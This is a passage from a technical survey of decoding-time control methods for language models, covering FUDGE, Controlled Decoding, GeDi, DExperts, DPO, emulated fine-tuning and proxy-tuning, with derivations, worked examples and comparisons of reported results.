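Ghazvininejad and colleagues also used human ratings to set the default strengths. In 62 sessions, paid users gave one to five stars to a default poem and to at least five versions with altered settings. For each strength, the researchers fitted a separate quadratic curve to the change in rating and moved the default to the curve's peak. The new defaults favoured topical and positive words and discouraged repetition. When 29 users compared poems from the old and new settings, they preferred the new ones 59% of the time. If each user made one comparison, that is 17 against 12, which could easily be chance. Still, the researchers were already using human judgments to adjust a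 decoding-time control in 2017, although the judgments set only seven numbers and the features came from dictionaries and simple rules.

### Learned discriminators

A word list can't detect when a sentence contradicts the one before it. *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2018) kept the weighted sum but replaced the word features with four trained models. One scored repetition, one relevance to the preceding passage, and one word choice. The fourth estimated the probability that two sentences neither contradicted nor followed from each other, since a sentence that follows from an earlier one merely repeats it.

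Holtzman and colleagues trained the repetition model on pairs of continuations of the same passage, one by a person and one by a machine, with the Bradley–Terry loss that developers later used for reward models. They trained the relevance and word-choice models with similar losses. But instead of having people compare the texts, they assumed that the human continuation was better, or, for relevance, that the true continuation was better than a random one from elsewhere in the corpus.

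The system also learned its own control strengths. It wrote a continuation, compared its total score with that of the human continuation, and adjusted the strengths to bring the two scores closer. For passages from novels, annotators preferred the system's continuations in 47% of cases and the base model's in 32%. For hotel reviews, the figures were 47% and 34%.

### The trouble with judging only the text so far

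Scoring a word by its own properties can work against the attribute the user wants. If a user wants a positive review and the text so far is "The hotel was anything but", a bonus for positive words favours "charming", which makes the sentence negative. The bonus also does not raise the score of a neutral word that makes a positive review more likely. To handle both cases, the decoder needs to score words using a prediction about the finished text.

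This criticism applies fully to *Hafez*, but only partly to Holtzman and colleagues. They trained all their scorers except the sentence-pair model on the openings of texts, because the decoder would have to score unfinished text. Each opening carried the label of the whole text, so an opening from a human continuation counted as human. This is close to the idea that later distinguished FUDGE, but Holtzman and colleagues gave no argument for why the resulting score was the right quantity to combine with the base model's probabilities.

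### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein supplied that argument by applying Bayes' rule to a single token. Write $x_{1:i}$ for the first $i$ tokens. Then

$$p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\;p(a \mid x_{1:i})$$

The first factor on the right is the base model's next-token probability. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given the text so far and the candidate token. To choose a token, the decoder multiplies the two factors for each candidate and rescales the products to sum to one.

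If the predictor is exact, these separate choices produce exactly the conditional distribution over whole texts. Averaged over the base model's next token, $p(a \mid x_{1:i})$ equals $p(a \mid x_{1:i-1})$, so the rescaling at each step is a division by the previous step's prediction. When the steps are multiplied together, all the intermediate predictions cancel:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\,\frac{p(a \mid x_{1:i})}{p(a \mid x_{1:i-1})} = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)}$$

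The right-hand side is the strength-1 target. Earlier weighted decoding had no such guarantee, because its word scores did not cancel in this way.

To train the predictor, Yang and Klein took texts with known labels, cut each one off after every token and gave every prefix the label of the complete text. If 70 of 100 texts that begin with a certain phrase are formal, that phrase appears in the training data with 70 positive labels and 30 negative ones. The classifier's best prediction is then 0.7, which is the probability that the complete text will be formal, not a measure of how formal the phrase itself is.

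The derivation uses a probability taken over the endings the base model would write, so the training texts should ideally be sampled from that model. Yang and Klein used 10 million GPT-2 samples for two of their three tasks. For the third, making translations more formal, they used an existing collection of formal and informal English, so the equation holds only approximately there.

Running the predictor on the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the method ran it only on the base model's 200 most likely tokens. A token outside the top 200 could not appear, however well it suited the attribute. This limit seems to have done little harm, since the success score in the topic task was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

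### The couplet experiment

Yang and Klein first tested whether systems could finish a rhyming couplet. They gave each system the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The system had to write a second line that was in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhymed with the first line, and ended a sentence. A program checked all three conditions.

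FUDGE trains a separate predictor for each of the three conditions and adds their log-probabilities to GPT-2's logits, which assumes the conditions are roughly independent. The rhyme predictor also receives the rhyme sound and the number of syllables left, so it can steer the line toward the rhyme several words in advance. To follow a line ending in "I fear", the system wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Without "pretty", the line would still have rhymed but would have been two syllables short.

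FUDGE met all three conditions in 44% of cases. GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task did so in 21%, while PPLM and unmodified GPT-2 never did. Shakespeare scored only 45%, mainly because the checker rejected loose rhymes, archaic pronunciations and any word missing from its pronouncing dictionary. A fifth of Shakespeare's lines contained a word missing from the dictionary.

The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative. Both systems learned from GPT-2 samples, which contained essentially no correct couplets, and the difference between them is far larger than chance would explain. PPLM's score of zero is weaker evidence for the value of looking ahead, because its predictors had to work from GPT-2's last hidden layer. Those for metre and rhyme were very poor, perhaps because that layer does not hold the information in an accessible form. Yang and Klein also point out that a system like *Hafez*,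 which rules out bad words in advance, could succeed every time. That approach only works for rules that a program can check word by word, so it can't handle attributes such as formality.

In the topic task, Yang and Klein gave each system a list of words on a topic and counted how many related words, not on the list, appeared in its text. FUDGE averaged 0.59 of these words per sample, PPLM 0.48 and unmodified GPT-2 0.22. Plain weighted decoding, which added a fixed bonus for every listed word, averaged only 0.14 because it often just repeated the list, an extreme case of the lost fluency that See and colleagues had noted. FUDGE's predictor estimated whether each listed word would appear later in the text, which let it approach a topic indirectly. In a sample about space, it mentioned "a mysterious ship" before it reached the listed word "Earth".

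This is good evidence against fixed bonuses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of foresight, because the predictor also used context, which the fixed bonus ignored. A fairer comparison would have been with a trained classifier that judged only the text so far.

### Controlled Decoding: from probability to expected reward

FUDGE needs a yes-or-no attribute, whereas a reward can be any number. The value function extends the idea to rewards. It is the expected reward of the finished text if the base model continues without any control:

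$$V(x_{1:i}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[r(x) \mid x_{1:i}\right]$$

Mudgal and colleagues called their method Controlled Decoding. For each token, they maximise the expected gain in $V$ times a strength $\lambda$, minus the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled next-token distributions. The best choice is

$$\pi(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\,e^{\lambda V(x_{1:i})}$$

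This has the form of the reweighted base model, applied to one token at a time. The decoder adds $\lambda V$ to the base model's logits, which is weighted decoding with a value function as its only feature.

To learn $V$, the CD-FUDGE version gives every prefix the reward of the complete response and trains a model to minimise the squared error. Yang and Klein had trained a classifier, but the principle is the same because both losses push the prediction for each prefix towards the average over its endings. Mudgal and colleagues' convergence proof requires responses from the base model. If they come from people or another model, the scorer learns the average reward under that source's endings. The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth enough and that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Researchers usually cannot verify the second of these assumptions for a large neural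 network, so the method is sound in principle, but the proof does not guarantee that a given training run will succeed.

Mudgal and colleagues also proposed a second version, CD-Q, which uses the fact that a prefix's value equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. They train the scorer to satisfy this equation at every token and to match the actual reward at the end. Because the base model's probabilities are already in the average, CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model did not write. It also avoids labeling each prefix with the reward of a single, possibly unusual ending. When they used both scorers to predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

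### The log of an average and the average of a log

Controlled Decoding differs from FUDGE even when the reward is the attribute's log-probability. FUDGE averages the attribute's probability over possible endings, then adds the log of that average to the logits. Controlled Decoding takes the log for each ending before averaging.

Suppose a decoder must choose between two prefixes that the base model considers equally likely. Every ending of prefix A has an attribute probability of 0.5. Prefix B has two equally likely endings, one with a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average probability is 0.5 for both, so FUDGE scores them equally. With $r = \log p(a \mid x)$, the expected reward is $-0.69$ for A but about $-2.31$ for B, because $\log 0.01$ is about $-4.6$. With $\lambda = 1$, Controlled Decoding chooses A about five times as often as B.

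The whole-text target from the previous section can settle which is right. Adding up the target's probabilities for all texts that begin with a given prefix gives the exact rule:

$$p_\beta(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[e^{r(x)/\beta} \mid x_{1:i}\right]$$

The log of this expectation, multiplied by $\beta$, is known as the soft value. For strength 1 and a log-probability reward, the expectation is just the average attribute probability, so FUDGE is exact. At other strengths, neither method is. The table gives the probability of choosing B, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$ as the strength:

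| Rule | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, with its prediction raised to the strength | 50% | 50% |
| Controlled Decoding, with a log-probability reward | 17% | 4% |
| Exact whole-text target | 50% | 66% |

At strength 2, the exact target gives B a higher probability because B offers the best ending and the decoder can steer towards it later. FUDGE doesn't capture this because it squares an average instead of averaging squares. Yang and Klein note that users could strengthen control by multiplying the predictor's output, but they decided against this because it departs from the Bayesian formula.

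Controlled Decoding undervalues B for a different reason. Its value function estimates the reward as if the base model will finish the text unaided, although the decoder will keep controlling every later token. This expected reward is close to the soft value when control is weak, but the two can differ greatly when control is strong. Avoiding B might still be sensible where a bad ending would do serious harm and later control is unreliable, but the developer would then be choosing caution over approximating the RLHF target.

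The example is close to the experiments, because Mudgal and colleagues' reward for helpfulness and harmlessness was a classifier's log-probability. They acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF and DPO. Their method therefore exactly solves one form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, but not the form developers usually use to tune models. *Q♯* (2025) starts from the soft value instead. It learns the whole distribution of the future reward, which is enough to compute the average of the reward's exponential.

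### Choosing among blocks of text

Best-of-K sampling is a much simpler way to use a reward model. It generates K complete responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It works well, but the user must wait for all K responses to finish, and reaching a high reward may take a large K.

Mudgal and colleagues combined best-of-K sampling with their prefix scorer. Their blockwise method samples K short continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats until the response ends. This discards poor openings without finishing them, and the first text can appear after only M tokens.

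When the reward was response length, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-K with K = 50, at a similar KL divergence and with roughly an eighth as many samples. Mudgal and colleagues chose length because a program can measure it perfectly, which also makes it an unusually easy reward to predict.

On helpfulness and harmlessness, the token-by-token versions barely improved on the baselines. The blockwise versions did much better, but no version matched best-of-K, and blockwise CD-Q also fell short of it on summarisation. The prefix scorers were probably part of the problem, because they were weak even on complete responses and so were unlikely to be reliable on unfinished ones. In a test by Mudgal and colleagues, the scorers picked the preferred of two complete responses about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

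A value function is defined for one base model, because it averages over that model's endings. Yet Mudgal and colleagues used CD-Q scorers trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model on two larger ones without retraining, and the scorers performed about as well as best-of-K. All three models belong to the same family and presumably write similar endings, so the result does not show that a scorer would work on an unrelated model.

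### Reward models on unfinished text

Training a value function takes time and data. Developers often already have a reward model, so one shortcut is to apply it directly to the partial response, as ARGS does (Khanov and colleagues, 2024). *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. The standard reward-model loss compares only complete responses, so it doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes. A reward model could score every complete response perfectly and give 0 to every unfinished one, in which case the decoder would follow the base model until the last token.

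That is a worst case. Real reward models are neural networks that generalise from complete responses to partial ones, and how well they do so is an empirical question. As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues also trained the reward model on prefixes, treating each prefix of the preferred response as preferred to the prefix of the same length from the rejected one. This applies FUDGE's labelling scheme to comparisons. They cite FUDGE as an earlier guided-decoding method that, unlike theirs, did not use human preferences, but they do not present the labelling as borrowed.

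On summarisation with GPT-2 Large, their method reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 0.32 for Controlled Decoding. A model tuned with PPO scored slightly higher, at 2.41. On dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method's advantage over ARGS was smaller than the standard error, and picking the best of ten complete responses did far better than any token-level method. The comparison with Controlled Decoding used CD-FUDGE, whereas Mudgal and colleagues got their best results from blockwise CD-Q.

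Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that the problem is where the decoder cuts the text. A reward model may be unreliable on half a phrase but quite accurate on a complete thought. Their method looks for natural breaks by measuring the base model's uncertainty about the next token, which tends to be low inside a phrase and high at the start of a new one. At each break, it scores the text so far and either keeps the new segment or samples another. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, reward models were more accurate on these segments than on fixed-length ones, and the scores correlated more strongly with those of the finished responses. The method cut decoding time by about 70% compared with existing methods. The two findings are compatible because a loss can allow arbitrary scores for prefixes without making every prefix's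 score arbitrary.

### Reward models that score every token

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, changed the form of the reward model itself. Their autoregressive reward model is a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward for a response is the log-probability that it assigns:

$$r(x) = \sum_i \log \pi_r(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Xu and colleagues train the reward model on ordinary comparisons of complete responses, but because the reward is a sum over tokens, training also divides it among them. The decoder multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by $\pi_r^{1/\beta}$ and runs each model only once per token. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could guide a 70-billion-parameter base model this way. Xu and colleagues report that the method clearly outperformed earlier decoding-time methods and matched DPO.

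They also prove that this form can express any set of preferences that an ordinary reward model can. The proof covers rewards for complete responses, but does not show that choosing token by token samples from the whole-text target. Suppose that prefix A in the earlier example has one ending and prefix B has two. A perfectly trained $\pi_r$ would give the three endings probabilities proportional to 0.5, 0.99 and 0.01, making B twice as likely as A. At strength 1, the decoder would choose B two thirds of the time, although the exact target chooses it half the time. The difference arises because $\pi_r$ adds B's two endings together at full value, whereas the target weights each by how likely the base model is to write it.

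By 2026, researchers treated this gap as a normal limitation of the approach. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents a procedure for choosing how heavily a safety penalty counts against a helpfulness reward. The procedure's exact interpretation holds for methods that choose among complete responses. The paper calls it a heuristic for token-level guidance, because token-level methods do not reproduce the target's next-token probabilities. Choosing the best of several complete responses also gave the paper's best results among decoding-time methods.

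Another response is to do without a value function. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, note that an earlier method had used 349,000 prompts to train one. They add random noise to the vector from which the model computes its logits, generate complete responses, and score them with an ordinary reward model. They then shift the average of the noise towards the values that produced high rewards, and repeat. For a given number of samples, this reached higher rewards than best-of-K sampling. The method avoids the problem of scoring partial responses because the reward model scores only finished text, but the user has to wait for several rounds of generation.

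### Judging output as it streams

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A safety filter that waits for the complete answer may act only after the user has read the harmful part, so a streaming filter has to judge a prefix. Like FUDGE's predictor, it can estimate from the text so far how likely the finished answer is to have a given property. Developers can train such a filter by labelling every prefix with the verdict on the complete answer. The filter only needs to stop the answer when the predicted risk passes a threshold. Mudgal and colleagues mention streaming as a possible application of their blockwise method, which would instead choose safer text before displaying it.

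Checking after every token doesn't cause many false alarms if the predictions are accurate. On average, the next prediction equals the current one, as in the equation behind CD-Q, and a standard inequality for such sequences limits how often they can reach a high value. If 1% of the answers to some prompt would be harmful, a filter with a threshold of 50% would stop at most 2% of all answers, and at least half of those it stopped would have turned out harmful. This holds only if the predictions are accurate for the model that is writing. A filter trained on another model's answers, or on text that people wrote, has no such guarantee.

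A streaming filter trained on labelled prefixes would closely resemble FUDGE, but its developers could have got the idea elsewhere. Holtzman and colleagues were already training on prefixes in 2018. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) also trains a classifier on every prefix of each sample, to distinguish human from machine text, and credits the practice to 2020 work by Scialom and colleagues that predates FUDGE. Anyone who needs to classify unfinished text has an obvious reason to train on it, so evidence of influence would have to come from a citation or a reused derivation.

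## Comparing two language models: from experts and anti-experts to implicit rewards

A classifier normally scores one text at a time, so FUDGE has to run its predictor on every candidate token. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it runs. If one model is built to predict text with an attribute and another to predict text without it, comparing their probabilities scores all the candidates at once.

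### GeDi: a classifier built from two predictions

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a class-conditional language model, which, like CTRL, changes its predictions according to a control code. They ran it twice on the text so far, once with the code for the wanted attribute, $c$, and once with the code for its opposite, $\bar{c}$. Bayes' rule then turns the two predictions into a classification:

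$$P(c \mid x_{1:i}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:i} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:i} \mid c) + P(\bar{c})\,P(x_{1:i} \mid \bar{c})}$$

Each $P(x_{1:i} \mid c)$ is a product of token probabilities, and the decoder has already computed all the factors except the last in earlier steps. Two runs, one for each class, can therefore classify the text with every possible next token. The decoder raises the resulting class probability to a power greater than 1 and multiplies it by the base model's probability. This is weighted decoding with a new kind of discriminator.

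Krause and colleagues departed from Bayes' rule in two ways. They divided the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which worked better for texts of varying length but reduces the effect of any single token as the text grows. They also removed many of the tokens that the classifier scored lowest. Because language models tend to classify less accurately than models trained for classification, Krause and colleagues added a classification loss to the usual language-model loss.

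The comparison cancels whatever the two predictions have in common. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability whether the review is positive or negative, so the word gains little from the comparison. Krause and colleagues tested this by having models continue passages from books. When a 345-million-parameter model trained on film reviews wrote positive text directly, annotators thought 61% of its output resembled film reviews. When the same model guided a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model instead, only 2% did. The guided text was also rated more positive, at 3.65 on a five-point scale compared with 3.36. Each condition had only 50 texts, so the difference in sentiment could be chance, but the difference in resemblance to reviews is far too large for that.

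For toxicity, GeDi lowered the average human rating from 1.45 to 1.17 on a three-point scale without lowering the ratings for language quality.

### DExperts: adding the difference to the logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, dropped the classification step. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on wanted text, the expert, and another on unwanted text, the anti-expert. At each step, they added the difference between the two models' logits to the base model's logits $z$:

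$$\tilde{P}(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

Here $z^{+}$ comes from the expert, $z^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ is the control strength. A model's logits are its log-probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token, so the rule can also be written as a ratio:

$$\tilde{P}(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) \propto P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\left(\frac{P^{+}(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})}{P^{-}(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

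Suppose only three tokens are possible at the start of a text. The table compares DExperts with Bayes' rule as GeDi uses it, assuming the classes are equally common and leaving out GeDi's adjustments.

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Bayes' rule | DExperts, strength 1 | DExperts, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
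| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The expert is four times as likely as the anti-expert to choose C, so at strength 1 DExperts multiplies C's probability by 4 before rescaling, and it multiplies A's by one third. Under Bayes' rule the factors are much closer together, at 0.80 for C and 0.25 for A. These factors are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, while the ratio DExperts uses has no upper limit.

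GeDi and DExperts differ in the same way as two of the rewards discussed earlier. GeDi's factor is the probability of the attribute. In DExperts, the ratio of an ideal expert's probability to an ideal anti-expert's is proportional to the attribute's odds, so the reward is in effect the log-odds.

The two rules also behave differently as a text gets longer. Under plain Bayes' rule, once the text clearly has the attribute, nearly every candidate scores close to 1, so the steering weakens. In DExperts, the evidence from earlier tokens cancels, so the steering stays at full strength. Liu and colleagues found that DExperts steered text more effectively than GeDi, but the two systems used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the formula.

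Both methods can respond to more than the meaning of individual words. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither "her" nor "his" is toxic, but an anti-expert trained on toxic text gives "her" a higher probability because of the sentences that tend to follow it. FUDGE learns these links between a word and what follows from labelled prefixes, whereas an expert and an anti-expert learn them from ordinary language-model training on complete texts.

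### Why the base model should choose the candidates

The ratio can be badly wrong for rare tokens. Suppose a fourth token, D, is perhaps a word fragment that makes no sense at this point. The base model and the expert both give it a probability of 0.001, and the anti-expert gives it 0.00001. The ratio is 100, but it may be mostly noise, because a small collection of comments is too little data to estimate such tiny probabilities accurately. At strength 1, D's probability rises to about 7%. At strength 2, the ratio is squared to 10,000, and the decoder would choose D about 73% of the time.

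Liu and colleagues prevented this by truncating the base model's predictions before adding the experts. They used nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, 0.9 in their experiments. In the example, it would keep A, B and C and discard D. Truncating after adding the experts would keep D, because at strength 2 it becomes the most likely token. As with FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates, some suitable tokens can no longer appear.

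GeDi's filter instead removes tokens that the classifier scores poorly. This strengthens control but does not protect against a token with a high score and a tiny base probability. GeDi's factors provide some protection, since none can be larger than 1.

### Choosing the two corpora, and steering with 650 comments

To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million comments from the same source that no annotator had marked as toxic. The expert was meant to model the same kind of writing as the anti-expert, so that the difference between them would mainly reflect toxicity. Liu and colleagues did not expect the expert itself to be free of bias.

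DExperts also tests a version that replaces the expert with the base model. On neutral prompts, an anti-expert for negative sentiment raised the share of positive continuations only from 50% to 61%, compared with 94% for the full method. The sentiment models were trained on film reviews, so a negative anti-expert differs from GPT-2 in subject as well as sentiment. Subtracting it probably also pushes the text away from films, which wastes some of its effect on changing the subject.

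DExperts needed little data. Using about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the original set, and the same number of non-toxic ones, it reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did. Fine-tuning took about three minutes on one GPU. More data gave better results, and an automatic classifier measured toxicity, so the experiment does not show that 650 comments capture everything readers would find offensive. Still, it suggests that the small models only had to learn how toxic text differs from non-toxic text, since the base model already supplied the grammar, knowledge and relevance to the prompt.

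### DPO: a reward inside a tuned model

DPO reaches a similar ratio from the opposite direction. Rafailov and colleagues started from the optimum of the RLHF objective, $\pi^*$, which is the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ reweighted by a reward. They took logarithms and solved for the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

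$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. But it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and Bradley–Terry preferences depend only on differences in reward, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then replaced the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The term that remains is the implicit reward:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

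For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w)}\right)$$

Minimising $L$ makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward predicts that people would choose the preferred response 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it predicts only about 53%. To reach 80% with $\beta = 0.1$, training would have to multiply the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by about a million. For responses of 100 tokens, that is an average factor of only about 1.15 per token.

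Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response, and it shrinks as the preferred response's reward rises above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

One experiment in the DPO paper was a traditional controllable-generation task, in which GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. DPO reached higher rewards than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. The classifier also scored the results, so they are good evidence of how well DPO optimises a reward but little evidence of the text's quality. In a separate test, people preferred DPO's summaries of forum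 posts to PPO's 58% of the time.

### The two ratios side by side

DExperts multiplies the base model's probabilities by the expert's probability divided by the anti-expert's, raised to the power $\alpha$. DPO's ratio compares the tuned model with its reference:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = e^{\hat{r}(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the implicit reward. The methods meet if the base model also serves as the anti-expert. At strength 1 the base model then cancels, and the decoder simply samples from the expert. A DPO-tuned model is such an expert. The ratio is already in its weights, so there is nothing left to add during decoding.

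DExperts and DPO use different kinds of training data, though. DExperts trains each model separately on its own corpus, so the ratio of their probabilities reflects every difference between the corpora. If toxic comments were shorter than the others, or more often about politics, DExperts would favour longer or less political text. DPO trains the ratio directly on pairs of responses to the same prompt, which removes differences between prompts. It can still learn an irrelevant feature, such as greater length, if preferred responses tend to have it.

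DExperts and DPO also require different kinds of judgment. For DExperts, someone has to sort texts into wanted and unwanted, which is natural for an attribute such as toxicity. DPO needs only a choice between two responses, so people can express an overall preference without classifying each text. But the ratio cannot separate the reasons for people's choices. A developer could remove a toxicity expert and keep a sentiment expert, but a model tuned on general preferences has no separate part for politeness.

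Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so an implicit reward also scores each token. If training reached the optimum, this score would measure how much each token changed the soft value, which the ideal decoder in the previous section uses. A tuned model and its reference together would then contain the value function that reward-guided decoding estimates. That value function would be specific to the reference model, so using it with another model is an approximation.

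### Emulated fine-tuning: moving the ratio to a larger model

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, made that approximation deliberately. They took the ratio between a small tuned model and its untuned version and applied it to a large untuned model:

$$\tilde{\pi}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathrm{large}}(y)\;\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{small}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathrm{small}}(y)}$$

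This is the DExperts formula at strength 1, with the small tuned model as the expert and the small untuned model as the anti-expert. Any fine-tuned model is optimal for some KL-regularised reward, namely its log-ratio to the original model, so the reward interpretation does not require DPO and also covers models trained only by imitation.

Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small chat model answers with a city, but it may choose the wrong one. The small untuned model gives high probability to his year of birth as well as to cities, so the ratio of the chat model's probabilities to the untuned model's favours places over dates. A large untuned model might answer with a date, but it gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one. When the decoder applies the ratio to the large model's probabilities, the right city becomes the most probable answer.

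The formula defines a distribution over complete responses, but sampling from it exactly would be impractical, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the ratio to each next token and rescale the probabilities at every step. DExperts makes the same kind of approximation. To see what it loses, suppose a response can begin with A or B, and all three models give each opening 50%. A has only one ending. B has a good ending and a bad one. The small model gives the good ending a probability of 0.5 before tuning and 0.9 after, and the large untuned model gives it 0.9. Over complete responses, B's weight relative to A's is $0.9 \times 1.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1.64$, so the exact target begins with B 62% of the time. The token-by-token rule begins with B only half the time, because rescaling the probabilities of B's endings to sum to 1 discards the extra weight.

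Mitchell and colleagues used the method to study what models learn at each stage of training. Across three model families, increasing the size of the untuned model mostly improved factual accuracy, while increasing the size of the tuned pair mostly improved helpfulness. Combining a large untuned model with a small pair achieved nearly 70% of the accuracy gained by using a large tuned model instead of a small one. GPT-4 judged both properties. It agreed with paid human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error, in a set where about half of the answers did. When the researchers checked 30 disagreements themselves, they sided with GPT-4 in 77%. The general pattern seems credible, but the 70% figure deserves less confidence.

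A further experiment tested a safeguard against extreme ratios for unlikely tokens. The safeguard used the small tuned model's own predictions for those tokens instead of removing them. The mildest setting reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, but the two stricter settings raised them to about 0.35, so there was no clear benefit. Truncation may matter less here than in DExperts because the strength is only 1 and the models were trained on far more text.

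### Proxy-tuning: how close the substitute comes

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula as a practical substitute for tuning a large model. The method was tested on Meta's Llama 2 models, which come in untuned and chat versions. The 7-billion-parameter chat model served as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert, and together they steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter model.

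| Test | Untuned 70B | 7B chat alone | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm: following instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM: arithmetic word problems, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen: toxic responses (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA: multiple choice, accuracy | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA: open answers, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

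On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and the 70B chat model, but on arithmetic it closed only about 53%. On the open questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, it beat the chat model and so closed more than 100% of the gap, which raised the average. It averaged about 79% on the other four tests.

Measuring from the untuned model also makes proxy-tuning look better. An untuned model does badly on these tests partly because it often doesn't respond to the question at all, so the 88% figure mostly measures the difference between a model that responds to instructions and one that doesn't. Anyone who uses proxy-tuning already has the small chat model, so its scores are a fairer starting point. Measured from there, proxy-tuning closed about 70% of the remaining gap on AlpacaFarm, 31% on arithmetic and 27% on the multiple-choice questions.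 These gains are still useful, and they don't require changing the large model's weights.

A more specialised expert helped with arithmetic. When Liu and colleagues trained the small model on GSM's own training problems, the expert alone scored 40.6, the proxy-tuned 70B model 53.9 and a directly tuned 70B model 67.9. Proxy-tuning worked less well for code. On one programming test, the 7B code expert scored 68.9 alone but only 65.7 when used to proxy-tune a 13B model.

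Grouping the terms differently shows why the larger model doesn't always help:

$$z^{\mathrm{large}} + (z^{+} - z^{-}) = z^{+} + (z^{\mathrm{large}} - z^{-})$$

The right-hand side starts with the small expert and adds the difference between the large and small untuned models. That difference adds the benefit of a larger general model, but specialised code training may already have supplied most of that benefit. The same difference is the basis of contrastive decoding, published in 2023 by Xiang Lisa Li, Ari Holtzman and colleagues, which favours tokens to which a large model gives a much higher probability than a small one does. Contrastive decoding uses the small model as an anti-expert for general quality, so neither model needs tuning. A difference in log-probabilities can be largest for a token that is very unlikely under both models, so contrastive decoding has the same risk as DExperts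 did with token D.

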